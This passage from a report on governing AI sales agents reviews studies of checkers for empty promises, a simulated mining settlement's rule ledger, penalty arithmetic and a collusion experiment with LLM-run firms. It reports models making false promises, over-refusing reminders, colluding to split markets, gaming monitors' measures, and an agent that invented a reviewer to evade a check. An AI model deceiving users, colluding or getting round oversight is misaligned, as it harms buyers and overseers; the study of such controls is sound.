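The facts helped only when the agent could do nothing about the request. Once it had a scheduler, knowing its limits did not make it use the scheduler more reliably. The card removed most failures when the models had no tools, but when they had a scheduler, it made them refuse reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting removed more failures and added less over-refusal, although the added over-refusal rose to 5.0 points when the models had memory instead of a scheduler.

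This comparison somewhat favours checking and rewriting, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then scored the results. If it missed a failure, the model did not rewrite the reply and the failure did not count. Rewriting also doesn't change the agent's tool calls, so a user who asked for a reminder gets an honest answer instead of a false promise, but still gets no reminder.

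To test the checker, two people labelled 300 replies, and they agreed almost completely on the 100 that both of them read. The checker caught 92% of the failures they found, but they considered 31% of the replies it flagged acceptable. In most of these cases, the checker had mistaken an honest refusal or a clarifying question for an empty promise. Tang and colleagues calculate that even if every such disagreement counts against the checker, the small models still failed in at least 31.5% of replies without tools.

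False alarms can be much more common in ordinary conversation. The researchers also ran the checker on 2023 and 2024 logs of people using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without tools. People reviewed 49 of the commitments it flagged as empty and confirmed only seven. Most of the others were promises inside something the user had asked for, such as a story or an email, or descriptions of what the assistant was about to do in the same reply. A seller's agent that drafts letters for customers would cause the same kind of false alarm.

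The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. If the model only rewrites an honest reply, the user may not notice. Blocking the reply would leave the user without an answer, and fining the seller for it would be worse. A checker with this error rate is therefore good enough to prompt a rewrite, but not to impose penalties without human review.

A seller that pays for a stronger model to check every reply might do as well to have that model write the replies. In this study, GPT-6.1 Sol checked every reply from the small models, which still failed in about 3.4% of replies without tools after rewriting. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the replies itself, it failed in 4.4% without any check.

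### Checking acts against a record

Programs can check what agents do more easily than what they say in English. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow, where agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. Whenever an agent attempts something, a program compares the attempt with the settlement's rules and the state of the simulated world. The program then either records the act in a permanent ledger or refuses it and gives a reason from a fixed list.

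In one experiment, the researchers told the agents about a batch of goods that did not exist. Agents that accepted the claim tried to act on it roughly 900 times in each simulated week, and the program refused all 5,455 attempts. Agents set to distrust the source made none. The check therefore kept the ledger correct but did not stop agents from wasting time on these attempts.

Refusals are also useful only if agents respond to them. When a resource was already reserved, the settlement's original agents, which followed fixed rules, tried to take it about 40 times per run. Agents controlled by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried at most three times. Marsden and colleagues are not certain that the model was responding to the refusals, because it also acted at a different pace.

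The program never had to reject a report of finished work, because all 2,581 of the language-model agents' claims to have completed a duty were true. No agent in these experiments searched for a way around the program, unlike the Mythos 5 agent on GitHub, which invented a second reviewer. Copperhollow is a simulation, and its builders ran the tests themselves.

A seller could build something similar for a few kinds of message, using a program that compares every stock figure with the warehouse database and every price with the sales manager's list. But Copperhollow's program has access to the true state of its world, while the seller's would have only the database, which may be wrong.

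### How large a penalty has to be

If no program can stop a violation in time, the remaining option is to make it unprofitable. Suppose that breaking a rule gains the seller G, that the chance of detection is p, and that a seller who is caught loses S. A seller that cares only about average profit will keep the rule if:

`p × S > G`

Pierucci and colleagues apply this condition to firms that collude, with G as the extra profit from collusion. They count a penalty equal to the average gain as sufficient, but that penalty leaves the seller indifferent between complying and breaking the rule.

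Suppose raising a promised price early earns the seller an extra $3 a unit, and the buyer notices and can prove it 40% of the time. The penalty must exceed $3 ÷ 0.4, or $7.50 a unit, to deter this. On an order of 40 units, the seller gains $120 and the penalty must be more than $300. A refund of the overcharge counts towards the penalty but is far too small by itself, because a seller that only returns the $3 when caught still keeps an average of $1.80 a unit.

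Honest sellers may also have to pay if the detector makes mistakes. If f is the chance of penalising a seller that kept its promise, honesty costs f × S on average, and the condition becomes:

`(p − f) × S > G`

| Chance of detecting a violation | Penalty needed with no false alarms | Penalty needed if f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $3.33 | $3.75 |
| 0.4 | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| 0.2 | $15.00 | $30.00 |

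No penalty will deter sellers from breaking promises if the detector penalises honest sellers as often as dishonest ones, because keeping a promise then does not protect the seller. Better detection reduces the penalty needed, so honest sellers lose less when the detector is wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the seller knows the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. An agent that has never seen the penalty and whose instructions do not mention it has no reason to consider it.

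### Who pays when the agent owns nothing

A software agent has no money, so the penalty usually falls on its principal, which may respond by changing the agent's instructions or adding a check on its invoices. Sanctions on principals therefore often work through the other two methods.

Penalties don't deter a principal that cannot pay or cannot be found. A penalty is also limited to what the principal stands to lose. If that is only $5 a unit, deterring a gain of $3 a unit requires a detection rate above 60%. A marketplace could solve this by collecting a deposit before the seller makes an offer. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed $300, and an honest seller could not use that money while the offer was open.

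A marketplace could also suspend the agent. The principal would then lose future sales, but suspension has little effect if the principal can return the next day with a new agent under another name. A deposit works better against such a principal because the marketplace already holds the money.

An agent can also respond to a penalty directly if its instructions make the penalty part of its goal. For example, if the seller tells its agent to maximise profit after fines, and the agent can see the fines, the agent has a reason to avoid them. An experiment on collusion used this method.

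### Banning collusion and fining it

Pierucci and colleagues tested their governance graph in a simulated market with two firms and two products. A language model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise the firm's profit. In each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not send each other messages, but they could see past prices and market shares. Each could earn more by concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

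The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of collusion and imposed penalties, starting with a warning. This was followed by fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a persistent offender could be suspended.

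The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 according to how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in a competitive equilibrium.

| Result | No rule | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a grade of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with a grade of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the average grade in all six combinations of models. The written ban had little effect overall, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average grade was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

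Much of the improvement probably came from agents changing course after a warning or a fine, not just from reading the rules. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total. In the runs with penalties, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average.

The penalties may not explain all of the improvement. In the third condition, each agent also received a notice every round with its current status and advice such as "Diversify across commodities", while agents under the written ban got the same fixed text throughout. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would have shown how much the advice achieved by itself. The program also checked for the same kinds of specialisation and market dominance that the researchers used to grade the results, so agents could learn fairly directly from the notices how to get a better grade. Pierucci and colleagues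 acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy such measures without competing properly.

### When an instruction is enough

The written ban did little against collusion, but the directive card in the study by Tang and colleagues removed 40.6 of the 45.9 points of failure when agents had no tools. This is probably because the agents had different incentives. A model gains nothing by promising a reminder it cannot send, so the card did not conflict with another goal. The market agents had orders to maximise profit, and collusion was profitable. Even the ban included an instruction for each agent to choose the quantities that would maximise its firm's profit.

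The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this explanation is tentative. But it fits the tests by Wei and colleagues on who may release a promise, in which a one-paragraph policy almost entirely stopped gpt-6.1-sol from wrongly dropping promises. Those agents had no reward for dropping a promise either. A rule against unauthorised discounts will therefore probably work less well if the seller also orders the agent to close as many sales as possible.

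### From quantities to sentences

The market result applies only partly to what agents say. The firms broke the rule through their output, which a program could measure exactly. For a statement like "We should be able to keep the price around $5,000", somebody first has to decide whether it is a promise. That is harder than the question the checker for empty commitments had to answer, and 31% of that checker's flags were wrong.

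The agents also played many rounds, so they could see a fine and adjust. A buyer who makes a single purchase doesn't benefit from what the seller's agent learns afterwards. And the fines reduced the profit that each agent was trying to maximise. In a real company, the accounts department might pay the fine while the sales agent's instructions still mentioned only revenue.

Enforcement works best for numerical promises between companies that trade regularly. If a seller's agent promises a price of $5,000 until Friday, a program can check every invoice against that promise, and the agent has a chance to do better on the next order. Enforcement works worst for true but misleading statements, because detecting them requires judging what the buyer would have understood.

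### A place for each rule in the sales thread

These differences suggest where the seller's main rules belong.

| Rule for the seller's agent | What would reveal a violation | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| State only the stock figure in the current record | The message and the database | Check before delivery |
| Promise no price without approval | The message and the manager's approval | Check before delivery |
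| Promise a technician's call only after booking one | The message and the booking | Check before delivery |
| Keep a promised price | A later invoice or price change | Check on invoices, with a penalty for increases made elsewhere |
| Make sure the technician calls | The absence of a call | Penalty |
| Do not invent a rival bidder | Facts outside the thread | Training, with a penalty if the truth comes out |
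| Do not mislead with true statements | What the buyer was likely to understand | Training and instructions |

The checks in the first three rows are reliable only if the program can tell which messages they apply to. A typed record would help. For the technician's call, the program should also compare the details of the promise with those of the booking. The checker in the study of empty commitments looked only at whether the agent had used a suitable tool, so an agent that promised a call on Tuesday and booked it for Wednesday would have passed.

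Somebody also has to decide what happens to a message that the program holds back. If the agent can rewrite it, the buyer may wait only a few seconds, but an agent trying to make the sale may look for wording that gets through. Sending the message to the sales manager avoids this. But if the program had an error rate like that of the checker for empty commitments, almost a third of the messages she received would be harmless, and she might start approving messages without reading them.
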